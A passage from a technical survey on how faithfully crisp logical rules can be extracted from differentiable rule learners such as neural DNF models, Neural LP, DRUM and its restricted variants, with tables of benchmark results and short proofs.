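c &\leftarrow \neg a_1 \wedge \neg a_2 \wedge \neg a_3 \wedge \neg a_5
\end{aligned}$$

where $\neg$ means "not". Each rule leaves out one of the three minor conditions.

For any soft conjunction with true-or-false inputs, the rule that keeps all the conditions is sound, because the node is true whenever every condition is met. The rule that keeps only the conditions with weights of at least half the largest is complete, because the node is never true when one of these conditions is unmet. A single rule can be both only if the smaller weights add up to less than half the largest. Any cut-off between the smaller and larger weights then gives this rule. If the smaller weights add up to more, the node encodes several rules at once and no cut-off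 can reproduce it. Baugh and colleagues call such nodes *entangled* and report that they are common in trained models, even when an extra training penalty pushes the weights towards 0, 6 and −6.

Thresholding can also fail without any entangled nodes, because it usually applies one cut-off to the whole network. Suppose one conjunction has weights of 8, 8 and 3, and another has weights of 2 and 2. The exact rule for the first node leaves out the condition with weight 3, because 3 is less than half of 8, so the cut-off must be at least 3. The second node needs both of its conditions, which requires a cut-off below 2, so no single cut-off works for both nodes. Pruning may solve this by removing the 3 beforehand.

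### From 20 bird species to 200

The 2023 experiments by Baugh and colleagues show at which stage the losses occur. The data describe 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species by attributes such as bill colour and wing pattern, and the network receives only these attributes. With three species, the rule for the Laysan albatross has a single condition, a white crown.

The score is the Jaccard score averaged over all birds. A bird scores 1 if the rules predict only the right species, 1/2 if they predict the right species and one other, 1/3 if they predict the right species and two others, and so on. It scores 0 if they don't predict the right species.

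| Species | Soft model | After pruning | After fine-tuning | After thresholding | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10, 15 or 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

With 200 species the score falls by 0.775, and thresholding accounts for 0.723 of this. Extraction hardly changes the score at any size.

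Since the soft model predicts exactly the right species for every test bird, these scores also bound how often the rules agree with it. The rules score at most 1/2 on any bird where their prediction differs from the model's. They therefore disagree with the model on between 6.7% and 13.4% of birds with 25 species, and on at least 77.5% with 200 species.

The soft model got its perfect scores on an easy test. To remove inconsistent annotations, Baugh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, and they used the values from the training data for the test birds as well. The network therefore only had to distinguish at most 200 fixed lists of attributes, all of which it had seen in training. This makes the crisp rules' errors more serious, because they occur on inputs that the network trained on. All the runs used the same random seed, so the drop at each size is a single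 observation and might differ in another run.

### Why exclusive classes suffer most

Baugh and colleagues attribute the losses to mutual exclusivity. A bird belongs to one species, so with 200 species the rules must make one conclusion true and the other 199 false. An ordinary classifier avoids this requirement because it picks the class with the highest output. If the outputs for three species are −2, 1.5 and 3, it picks the third. But a logical reading counts every positive output as true, so the bird would belong to both the second and third species.

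The usual training loss for classification only pushes the right output above the others. When Baugh and colleagues used it to train a plain neural DNF model on three bird species, the highest output was always correct, but the Jaccard score was 0.333. The score was 0.100 with 10 species and 0.005 with 200. A model that assigns every bird to every species gets exactly these scores.

They therefore added a fixed layer during training in which a species counts as true only if no other species does. This layer trains the network to make one output positive and all the others negative. The soft scores in the table come from networks trained this way. They then removed the layer before pruning and thresholding, so nothing kept the classes exclusive while the weights changed.

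Even a small error rate for each species can then make most answers wrong when there are many species. Suppose rounding causes the rules to assign each incorrect species to 1% of birds, independently of the others. With 20 species, 83% of birds are assigned no incorrect species, but with 200 species, that falls to about 14%.

If the labels don't exclude each other, an extra label affects only its own score. Baugh and colleagues tested this on space shuttle reports, where the conditions are the words in a report and the labels are types of anomaly that can occur together. They measured macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores.

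| Labels | Soft model | After pruning | After fine-tuning | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.635 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.362 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 22 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.094 |

Thresholding changes the score by at most 0.015. The score falls sharply only with 15 labels, where it drops by almost half, but nearly all of that drop happens during pruning and fine-tuning.

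The comparison with the birds is not entirely fair, because the soft models for 15 and 22 labels are so poor that their scores had little room to fall. An ordinary network of the same size reached 0.545 with 22 labels. A test on artificial data, generated from known rules without noise, avoids this problem. With 25 labels that can occur together, macro F1 fell only from 1.000 to 0.987, while with 25 exclusive classes, the Jaccard score fell from 0.995 to 0.226. Part of this difference comes from how the scores are calculated, since one false class halves the Jaccard score of a case but hardly affects an average over 25 labels. But a false class is also a problem for a user who needs a single answer. The number of classes doesn't determine the loss by itself, since the rules for 25 bird species lost only 0.067.

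Multi-class tasks also lost more performance in FLARE, a system with a different design. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) describes FLARE's rules as soft rules that add to the classes' scores. Keeping only the ten rules that fire most strongly lowered performance by 2.44 points on multi-class datasets and 0.32 points on binary ones. In a separate test on four datasets, letting each rule support only one class lowered performance by between 5.35 and 27.61 points on those with more than two classes. FLARE doesn't round weights to 6 and 0, but these results suggest that decisions among many classes often depend on adding up many small contributions, which are lost when only some rules are kept.

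### Splitting an entangled node

Baugh and colleagues' 2025 method, *disentanglement*, replaces a soft conjunction with several crisp ones. It finds exclusion sets, sets of conditions whose weights add up to less than half of the largest weight. The node can be true even if all the conditions in such a set are unmet, so a rule may leave them out. The method keeps only the exclusion sets that can't be extended and, for each one, writes a rule containing all the conditions outside the set.

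For example, suppose conditions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have weights of 10, 4, 3 and 1. The limit is 5, so a rule may leave out $b$ alone, or $c$ and $d$ together. It can't leave out $b$ and $d$, because 4 + 1 is not less than 5. The result is two rules of different lengths, $a \wedge c \wedge d$ and $a \wedge b$.

Baugh and colleagues prove that every soft conjunction has such a set of rules, which gives the same yes-or-no answer as the conjunction on every input made up of 1s and −1s. Their proof starts with one rule for each input on which the node is true, consisting of the conditions that this input meets. These rules cover all of those inputs. They cover no others, because any input that satisfies a rule meets every condition that the rule's original input met, so its unmet weight is no larger and the node is true for it too. Removing every rule that is a longer version of another leaves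 the rules that the exclusion sets give.

Each new conjunction then takes over the original node's connection to the disjunction. If the disjunction uses the node in negated form, the method needs rules for when the node is false. The node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 has five such rules: $a_1$ alone, $a_5$ alone, and one for each of the three pairs of minor conditions that can fail.

Baugh and colleagues compared the fall in F1 after thresholding with the fall after disentanglement on ten datasets:

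| Dataset | Type of task | Drop with thresholding | Drop with disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | binary | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | binary | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mushroom | binary | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | binary | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Car | multi-class | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Covertype (forest types) | multi-class | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| ARA (gene network) | multi-label | 0.085 | 0.007 |
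| Budding yeast | multi-label | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast | multi-label | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Mammalian cell cycle | multi-label | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Disentanglement does better on nine of the ten datasets. On Covertype it does worse by 0.007, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.004, so the two methods may be equally good there.

For Car and Covertype, Baugh and colleagues make only the conjunctions crisp and leave the disjunctions soft, so the final rules assign probabilities to the classes. In one example from Car, two conjunctions hold and the rule gives one class a probability of 0.806, another 0.171 and the remaining two small values. The classes stay exclusive because the probabilities add up to one, but part of the program is still a set of learned numbers. These results therefore don't show that disentanglement solves the problem with exclusive classes.

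The extracted programs show what the entangled nodes had learned. In the model of budding yeast, for example, one gene has five rules with four conditions each. Each rule omits a different one of the same five conditions, so together the rules require at least four of the five. Thresholding could only have required all five conditions or permanently dropped some of them.

In a DNF, such counting rules quickly become long. Suppose a node has one weight of 21 and twenty weights of 1. Up to ten of the conditions with weight 1 may fail, so the shortest equivalent DNF has 184,756 rules, one for each way to choose the ten conditions that a rule leaves out. The running time of disentanglement grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and Baugh and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds in their timing test. They suggest making the network sparser beforehand. On their ten datasets, the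 final programs were still short, with between 4 and 48 rules on average.

### Values between true and false

The proof for disentanglement only covers inputs that are exactly 1 or −1. Measurements such as age or blood sugar need a cut-off $t$ before they can enter a rule. Baugh and colleagues learn a soft cut-off, $\tanh((x-t)/T)$, which is positive when the measurement $x$ is above $t$ but may be far from 1. The crisp rule contains only the condition $x > t$.

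This can change the answer even if no weight needs rounding. A conjunction with two weights of 6 has a bias of −6. If both conditions have the value 0.4, the total is 2.4 + 2.4 − 6 = −1.2 and the node is false. The crisp rule counts both conditions as true, so its conclusion is also true. Baugh and colleagues mention this missing guarantee as a possible reason for the result on Covertype, where a neural network produces the conditions.

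Similar values arise inside every neural DNF model, because the disjunctions receive the outputs of the soft conjunctions. Baugh and colleagues give the example of a disjunction with a weight of 3.43 on conjunction $c_1$ and 1.28 on conjunction $c_2$. When all five inputs are false, $c_1$ is weakly false at −0.52 and $c_2$ is moderately true at 0.54. With a bias of 1.28, the disjunction totals about 0.19, so it is true. Replacing the two conjunction values with −1 and 1 changes the total to −3.43 + 1.28 + 1.28 = −0.87, which makes the disjunction false.

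Splitting the disjunction by its truth table would therefore describe its behaviour on inputs it never receives. Baugh and colleagues tried this and got worse results than with thresholding, so they disentangle only the conjunctions and still threshold the disjunctions. This thresholding may explain why some performance is lost on datasets such as Mushroom, whose inputs are strictly true or false.

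The losses can be much larger when a network learns the conditions from images. In 2021, Cingillioglu and Russo trained neural DNF models on pictures of small shapes to answer questions such as whether two shapes are the same or whether one lies between two identical ones. The table gives the median accuracy on new shapes for the model they used for extraction, trained on 1,000 images. Guessing would give about 0.50.

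| Task | Soft model | After pruning and thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Occurs | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| XOccurs | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| All tasks together | 0.99 | 0.55 |

With 5,000 training images, the last figure rose to 0.92, but XOccurs stayed at 0.51. Cingillioglu and Russo found that thresholding did consistently better than guessing only when the soft model's accuracy was at least 0.99.

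The thresholded models in this table still receive graded conditions from the image network. In one successful run on the "between" task, accuracy was 0.97 after thresholding. When Cingillioglu and Russo also rounded the conditions and passed them to a logic solver with the rule, the solver solved 91% of a batch of 64 images. The batch is small, but the result suggests a further loss that the table doesn't include. They also tried to match the most important learned condition to shape, colour or position, and could not. Readers of a crisp rule over such conditions can see exactly how the conditions combine, but still don't know what they mean.

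Intermediate values can be removed during training. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (Kusters, Kim and colleagues, 2022) computes each weight as $\sigma(u/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, $u$ is the learned number and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during training. The conditions go through a similar step. At a temperature of 0.0001, $u = 0.001$ already gives a weight of 0.99995. The paper describes the remaining difference between the network and its DNF as negligible. But the soft model is almost crisp by then, so this is little evidence of how well rounding would preserve a model with widely varying weights.

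### Checking the cut-off against the model

Neural DNF-MT, a 2025 model, learns policies, which tell an agent what to do in each situation. Baugh and colleagues compare the pruned and thresholded network with the original network rather than using a task score. If the policy always picks one action, the agent must still take the same path. If the policy is probabilistic, no action's probability may change by more than a set amount in any situation.

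Even so, thresholding changed the policy for the card game Blackjack. The network's preferred action differed from a reference strategy in 20.7% of situations and the extracted program's differed in 27.9%, so the network and the program must differ from each other in at least 7%. The share of games won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. A limit on each probability can't prevent all such changes, because a small shift can reverse the preference between two actions that are almost equally likely.

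The processed networks failed to finish a simulated taxi task within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of its 300 possible starting situations. The clearest success was in a corridor with three doors, where 26 of 32 training runs produced a network that reached the end, and 25 of these networks gave a crisp program that did so in the fewest possible steps. Baugh and colleagues also edited the rules for a changed goal and loaded them back into the network, which then solved the new task without retraining. But the corridor never varies, so a program that takes the same path as its network is shown to agree with it only in the situations along that path.

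In the one failed run, the disjunction for the third action has weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three conjunctions. In one situation, only the conjunction with the weight of 0.76 is true. The soft disjunction is false because 0.76 is less than half of 4.33. Rounding sets all three weights to 6, so any true conjunction makes the disjunction true. The third action then becomes true along with the first, although only the first is correct. A cut-off above 0.76 would remove the connection that causes the error. But the same cut-off applies to the weights within the conjunctions, so it would also remove the only condition of the conjunction with the weight of 1.29, because that condition has a weight of 0.56.

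## Rule confidences that count matches in a knowledge graph

In a neural DNF model, several small weights can add up to a decision that no single rule reproduces. Neural LP and DRUM, two influential rule learners for knowledge graphs, also add up the matches of a single rule, so each further way of matching it to the data raises a fact's score. Plain Datalog rules can't count their matches, and the rules extracted from these models often derive only a small part of what the models predict.

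### Following links by multiplying matrices

Knowledge graphs link pairs of entities by relations, as in contact(Alice, Bob) or diagnose(Bob, flu). Most are incomplete, and the usual task is to predict the missing facts from the known ones. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural LP, which does this with chain rules such as

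$$\text{diagnose}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{contact}(X,Z) \wedge \text{diagnose}(Z,Y)$$

The body of a chain rule connects $X$ to $Y$ through a sequence of relations. For example, $X$ has the disease $Y$ if $X$ has had contact with some $Z$ who has $Y$.

Each relation becomes a matrix with one row and one column for every entity. In the contact matrix, the entry in Alice's row and Bob's column is 1 if the graph contains contact(Alice, Bob) and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the contact matrix by the diagnose matrix follows both links at once. The entry for Alice and flu in the product is

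$$\sum_Z \text{contact}(\text{Alice},Z)\cdot\text{diagnose}(Z,\text{flu})$$

so each of Alice's contacts who has flu adds 1. If Bob and Carol both have flu, the entry is 2. The Datalog rule only needs one such person and treats a second as irrelevant.

Training has to find out which relation belongs at each position in the chain, so the soft model puts a weighted mixture of all relations there. DRUM, the system that Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, built on the same idea, computes

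$$\text{score}(x,y) = \Big[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{k} a_{j,i,k}\,M_k\Big]_{x,y}$$

where $M_k$ is the matrix of relation $k$, $a_{j,i,k}$ is its weight at position $i$, and $L$ is the greatest rule length. The outer sum runs over $N$ sub-models, each with its own weights, and $N$ is the model's rank. One extra relation links every entity to itself, so a shorter rule can fill the remaining positions by staying where it is.

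Multiplying out the brackets shows which rules the model contains. Take a single sub-model with two positions. The first has a weight of 0.8 on contact ($C$) and 0.2 on sharing a household ($H$). The second has 0.9 on diagnose ($D$) and 0.1 on exposure to a disease ($E$). Then

$$(0.8\,C + 0.2\,H)(0.9\,D + 0.1\,E) = 0.72\,CD + 0.08\,CE + 0.18\,HD + 0.02\,HE$$

Each term is a chain rule, and its coefficient is the rule's confidence, which is the product of the weights along the chain. With several sub-models, DRUM adds the products for the same chain.

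A single sub-model cannot choose its relations in pairs. Suppose the rules $CD$ and $HE$ are right, and $CE$ and $HD$ are wrong. Setting all four weights to 0.5 gives each correct rule a confidence of 0.25, but it gives each wrong rule 0.25 as well. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that this happens in general with one sub-model, and that enough sub-models can represent any set of rules without the unwanted ones. Neural LP has the same limitation for rules of the maximum length. In a small test in 2019, two students read each system's rules about family relations in order of confidence and stopped at the first wrong one. For "sister" they accepted three rules from Neural LP and ten from DRUM, for "father" two and five, and for "uncle" six from each. The students judged whether the rules were true, but a false rule with a high confidence can still describe the soft model correctly, because the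 model does add that confidence to its scores.

Yang and colleagues extract rules to visualize the model, not to replace it. They treat the weights as confidences that are meaningful in themselves, rather than as approximations to yes-or-no choices, so they keep the soft weights when the model makes predictions. Before printing the rules, they divide each confidence by the largest for the same relation, so the top rule always shows 1.00, however little it contributes to a score.

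### Two flu contacts but not one

Neural LP and DRUM rank possible answers by score, while rules either derive a fact or don't. To compare the models with rules, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022) and Wang and colleagues (2024) say that a model predicts a fact if the fact's score is above a prediction threshold $\beta$.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of counting with a DRUM model that has one sub-model and two positions. The first position has all its weight on contact and the second has all its weight on diagnose, so the weights are already crisp. The threshold is 1.5. Alice scores 1 if she has had contact with one flu patient, which is below the threshold, and 2 if she has had contact with two. The model therefore diagnoses flu only in people who have had contact with at least two flu patients.

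No Datalog program does the same. To see why, compare two graphs. In the first, Alice has had contact with Bob, who has flu. The second also contains Carol, who has flu and has had contact with Alice. A program that matches the model must derive Alice's flu from the second graph. Now write "Bob" wherever the derivation mentions Carol. Every fact in it is still true in the first graph, and Datalog allows two conditions to match the same person, so the program derives Alice's flu from the first graph too. The model does not. (A program could mention Carol by name, but the argument then works with any name that the program doesn't mention.)

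Tena Cucala and colleagues had proved the same result for Neural LP two years earlier. In their example, a two-link rule has a confidence of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75, so one match falls short of the threshold and two matches exceed it. Both theorems show that some models have no faithful Datalog program, but not how often this is true of trained models.

### Which rules survive the cut-off

The standard extraction procedure keeps every chain rule whose confidence is above a cut-off $\gamma$. Both papers prove that the rules are sound if $\gamma$ is at least $\beta$, because a single match of such a rule adds more than $\beta$ to the score, and other terms cannot lower it since no weight is negative. With a lower cut-off, the rules can be unsound. In the household example, a cut-off of 0.7 keeps the contact rule, whose confidence is 0.72. If the prediction threshold is 0.8, the rule derives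 flu for someone with a single sick contact, but the model does not.

The proofs compare one pass of the model with one round of rule application. A Datalog engine that keeps applying the rules spreads a diagnosis along a whole chain of contacts. As with ∂ILP, the engine may therefore derive facts that the model never predicts, unless the model is also run repeatedly on its own output.

Soundness at $\gamma \ge \beta$ comes at the cost of completeness. With a threshold of 0.8, none of the four rules in the household example has enough confidence, so the extracted program is empty. The soft model still makes predictions. If we ignore exposure, there are three basic ways to pass the threshold:

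| Alice's situation | Score | Can plain Datalog express it? |
|---|---|---|
| two contacts with flu | 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 | no |
| one contact and one housemate with flu | 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90 | yes |
| five housemates with flu | 5 × 0.18 = 0.90 | no |

The middle row needs only a rule with four conditions, two for the contact and two for the housemate. Both the model and the rule allow the contact and the housemate to be the same person. Datalog can express this rule, but the extraction procedure misses it because it handles one chain at a time.

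Extraction can also lose confidence when the soft model stores one rule in several places. A Neural LP model with three steps can place a one-link rule in the first, second or third step. If each placement has a confidence of 0.3, they add up to a score of 0.9 for one match. The extraction procedure compares each placement with the cut-off separately, so a cut-off of 0.5 discards the rule, even though the model would accept a fact based on that rule alone. DRUM has a similar problem with short rules. Its score adds the confidences for all the positions the "stay where you are" relation can take, while the extraction procedure uses only the highest.

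### How few predictions the rules derive

Both groups measured how much of a trained model's output the sound rules recover. They used the same 12 benchmarks, four versions each of three knowledge graphs. FB15k-237 contains general facts, mostly about media, sport and places; NELL-995 contains facts collected from the web; and WN18RR links words by meaning. The benchmarks are inductive, meaning that the entities in the test graph do not occur in training, so a model can use only general patterns and not what it has memorized about particular entities. The cut-off equalled the prediction threshold throughout.

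| | Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2022 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft model | Neural LP | DRUM, rank 3 |
| Greatest rule length | 3 | 2 |
| Prediction thresholds | nine, from 0.001 to 0.5 | four, from 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Share of predicted facts that the rules derive | 0% to 54% | 0% to 6.25% |

Neural LP's rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts on FB15k-237 and NELL-995, and typically between 5% and 30% on WN18RR. The share fell as the threshold rose, and at 0.5 it was zero on every benchmark. Tena Cucala and colleagues attribute this to the small confidences. With three steps, a confidence is the product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5, and $0.5^7$ is about 0.008. Whatever the weights are, softmax also makes the confidences for each relation sum to 1 over all rules and placements, so at most one can exceed 0.5 and fewer than ten can exceed 0.1.

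For DRUM, the rules derived less than 7% of the predictions in all 48 combinations of benchmark and threshold, and none in five of them. Lowering the threshold didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules are insufficient to explain the model's predictions. This is a fair reading, but the figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from counting. The derived facts also omit predictions that depend on two different rules, or on one rule in several places, and neither study separates the three causes.

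Overall fidelity, the share of possible facts on which the rules and the model agree, can be high even when the rules miss most of the model's predictions, because neither would derive almost any of the possible facts. Suppose a graph has 1,000 entities and one relation, which makes a million possible facts. If the model predicts 2,000 of them and the rules derive 100 of those and no others, fidelity is 99.8%, yet 95% of the predictions have no rule to explain them.

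### Rules that can count

Wang and colleagues' most direct remedy is to extend Datalog so that a rule can require different matches. The flu model then becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\text{diagnose}(X,Y) \leftarrow\ &\text{contact}(X,Z_1)\wedge\text{diagnose}(Z_1,Y)\\ \wedge\ &\text{contact}(X,Z_2)\wedge\text{diagnose}(Z_2,Y)\wedge Z_1\neq Z_2\end{aligned}$$

The rule contains two copies of the same chain and an inequality that stops both from matching the same person. For longer chains, it is enough for the two paths to differ in one entity along the way. The inequality treats different names as different entities. If Bob appears in the graph a second time as "Robert", the model and the rule both count him twice.

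A finite set of rules is enough, even though a graph can contain any number of matches. A rule with confidence $c$ passes the threshold on its own once it has $\lfloor \beta/c \rfloor + 1$ matches, where the brackets mean rounding down, and further matches don't change the result. In the household example this number is two for the contact rule and five for the housemate rule. Wang and colleagues' algorithm goes through every combination of the chains' match counts up to these limits and writes a rule for each combination whose total exceeds the threshold. They prove that the resulting program is faithful to the DRUM model.

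The algorithm has to consider a huge number of combinations, even when the knowledge graph has few relations. The first version of WN18RR has only nine. Each can be followed in either direction, which gives 18 chains of length one and 324 of length two. Even if the algorithm considered only "no match" and "one match" for each of these 342 chains, it would have to go through $2^{342}$ combinations, a number with 103 digits, for every relation it predicts. Wang and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and did not use it in their experiments.

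Individual rules can be unreadable too. If the threshold is 0.5 and a two-link chain has confidence 0.04, the rule for that chain alone needs 13 copies of it, which means 26 conditions and 78 inequalities. The condition "at least 13 matches" would be equivalent, but it requires a language with built-in counting. Tena Cucala and colleagues point out that such extensions drastically change how hard Datalog is to compute with.

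### Explaining one dataset

Explaining only the predictions that the model makes on a given graph takes much less computation. For each predicted fact, Wang and colleagues' second algorithm lists all the paths between the two entities, up to the maximum rule length. It counts how many paths follow each sequence of relations and writes a rule that requires those counts, up to the limits above. If Alice has had contact with seven flu patients, the rule for the flu model still requires only two.

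The resulting rules are sound on every graph, because each one describes a situation where the score exceeds the threshold, but they are complete only on the graph that produced them. If everyone the model diagnosed in that graph had two sick contacts, no rule covers a patient with five sick housemates. When such a patient arrives, the model makes a prediction that no rule explains until someone runs the extraction again.

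Extraction took up to 170 seconds on the first version of NELL-995 and at most 21 seconds on every other benchmark. A few entities in that version of NELL-995 have very many links, which produced up to 1.5 million paths. The extracted rules can be long because each one includes every sequence of relations that connects the two entities, however little it contributed to the score.

### Models that cannot count

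The other approach changes the soft model so that ordinary rules are enough. Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced every sum in Neural LP with a maximum. In the resulting model, max-Neural-LP, only the best match of the best rule determines the score, so a fact passes the threshold exactly when some rule with a confidence above the threshold matches. The old extraction procedure, which was incomplete for Neural LP, is therefore faithful for max-Neural-LP if its confidence cut-off equals the threshold.

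The change did not reduce accuracy in the 2022 tests, where max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural LP on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, often by a small margin. The largest difference was on the fourth version of NELL-995, where max-Neural-LP scored 60.7% and Neural LP scored 12.3%, mainly because Neural LP found only 6.8% of the missing facts. A difference that large probably comes more from a poorly chosen threshold or a bad training run than from any benefit of not counting.

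A faithful program can still be too large to read. The best thresholds for max-Neural-LP were typically around 0.00001. Because the confidences for a relation sum to 1, up to 100,000 of them could pass that threshold. Tena Cucala and colleagues do not report how many passed.

Wang and colleagues made two restricted versions of DRUM. SMDRUM uses a maximum within each sub-model but still adds up the sub-models, so it can combine different pieces of evidence without counting repeated matches. With three sub-models, each of its rules joins up to three chains. One example is the rule from their medical illustration, which requires both a symptom that indicates the disease and a contact who has it. MMDRUM also takes the maximum over the sub-models, which leaves only single chains. It can't represent a rule that combines two links between the same pair, such as

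$$\text{citizenOf}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{bornIn}(X,Y)\wedge\text{livesIn}(X,Y)$$

Wang and colleagues prove that faithful Datalog programs exist for both versions, but only MMDRUM's are easy to extract. The extraction algorithm for MMDRUM builds chains link by link and abandons a chain once its confidence falls to the threshold, because further weights can only lower it. Extraction took less than ten seconds on every benchmark. For SMDRUM, the algorithm must consider combinations of chains from different sub-models. With rules of up to three links, it had not finished after three hours on the first version of FB15k-237. That graph has 180 relations, which allow about 47 million chains per sub-model and around $10^{23}$ combinations of three chains.

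### The price in F1

Wang and colleagues trained all the DRUM variants with rank 3 and rules of up to two links, and chose each model's threshold to maximize F1 on validation data. They hid a quarter of each test graph's facts and mixed them with the same number of randomly chosen false ones. They used the 12 inductive benchmarks and the Family kinship data.

| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
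|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 V1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| FB15k-237 V2 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| FB15k-237 V3 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| FB15k-237 V4 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| NELL-995 V1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 V2 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| NELL-995 V3 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WN18RR V1 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR V2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WN18RR V3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
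| WN18RR V4 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

These are the soft models' scores, in percent. MMDRUM's crisp rules have the same scores as its soft model, since a faithful program gives the same answers. DRUM's plain extracted rules would presumably score far lower than its soft model, because they derive so few of its predictions.

On FB15k-237 and three of the four NELL-995 benchmarks, MMDRUM scores within two points of DRUM, so a user gives up almost no performance there to get rules that match the model exactly.

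The exception is NELL-995 V1, where F1 falls from 85.4 for DRUM to 31.9 for MMDRUM. MMDRUM makes no false predictions but finds only 19% of the hidden facts, compared with 76% for DRUM. The loss of counting can't be the main reason, because SMDRUM doesn't count repeated matches either and still reaches 81.4. Most of the fall appears only when the model can no longer add up its sub-models. Part of it may come from the choice of threshold, since the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, falls much less, from 84.4% to 66.9%.

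On WN18RR, the losses are between 6 and 14 points, and the restricted models make more false predictions. On V2, all of DRUM's positive answers were correct, but only 57% of MMDRUM's were. Both restrictions contribute to the loss. SMDRUM scores 4 to 7 points lower than DRUM, and MMDRUM scores another 3 to 7 points lower. So adding up evidence seems to be useful on this graph.

MMDRUM's advantage over DRUM on Family comes mainly from where the two models' thresholds lie. DRUM was more precise (97.0% against 93.3%) but found fewer of the hidden facts (82.9% against 92.9%). The areas under their precision-recall curves are 94.3% and 94.4%, so the two models rank facts about equally well.

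The Family rules also show what a faithful program can look like. One of MMDRUM's top rules is

$$\text{brother}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{brother}(X,Z)\wedge\text{brother}(Z,Y)$$

If Tom and Ben are brothers, this rule makes Tom his own brother, because nothing prevents $X$ and $Y$ from being the same person. The rule is sound for MMDRUM, so it reveals a mistake that the model also makes. SMDRUM's additional rules are harder to learn from. Under one of them, $X$ is a sister of $Y$ if $X$ is a sister of one of $Y$'s sisters and also a sister of someone whose brother is $Y$. Wang and colleagues judge many of these extra conditions irrelevant and take them as a sign of overfitting.

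MMDRUM is a separate model with its own training, so its rules explain only MMDRUM and may give different answers from a DRUM model that someone already uses. The practical options for explaining an existing DRUM model are plain rules, which are sound but miss most predictions, and counting rules, which cover a single dataset.

### Counting in later systems

Researchers were studying sound rules for graph neural networks, which pass numerical messages between linked entities, by 2022. Two papers from 2025 cover further kinds of these networks. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* gives a way to check whether a Datalog rule is sound for networks in which adding facts never lowers an output, and *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* covers networks that average over an entity's neighbours.

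*GLIDR* names path counting as one reason it is hard to extract rules from Neural LP and DRUM that reflect their behaviour. It caps every intermediate value at 1. With crisp weights, this removes counting completely, because one match already gives the value 1. In the soft model, matches can still add up below the cap. If a relation has a weight of 0.4, one matching entity contributes 0.4, two contribute 0.8, and three or more reach the cap. Rounding the weight to 1 makes all these cases equal, so a fact that was doubtful in the soft model because it had only one match becomes as certain as a fact with three.

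*GLIDR* also compares itself with Neural LP, DRUM and other differentiable rule learners on standard benchmarks, but the scores it lists for those systems all come from their soft models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well their crisp rules perform.

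## Choosing one logic gate from a weighted mixture

In the mail filter, the crisp rules failed because no candidate clause meant "any two of the three". Logic gate networks avoid this problem at each neuron, because a neuron has only two inputs and its candidates include every Boolean function of two inputs. Some well-trained networks lose almost no accuracy under argmax selection, but tiny rounding errors in individual neurons can still add up to a large error.

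### From sixteen gates to one

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) introduced these networks in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* to make classification fast. A circuit of logic gates uses only a processor's simplest operations, and one of their circuits classifies more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. They were not aiming for readability, and their image classifiers have between 48,000 and 5 million gates.

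Each neuron takes its two inputs from the previous layer. The connections are random and stay fixed, so training only chooses the gates. Two true-or-false inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, which makes $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. They include "and", "or", "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true), gates that pass on one input and ignore the other, and the constants 0 and 1.

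The soft versions treat the inputs $a$ and $b$ as independent probabilities:

| Gate | Soft output |
|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | $ab$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | $a+b-ab$ |
| exclusive or | $a+b-2ab$ |
| $A$ (ignores $B$) | $a$ |
| constant 1 | $1$ |

Each neuron has 16 trainable numbers and outputs a softmax-weighted mixture of all 16 gates, like the earlier mixtures of clauses.

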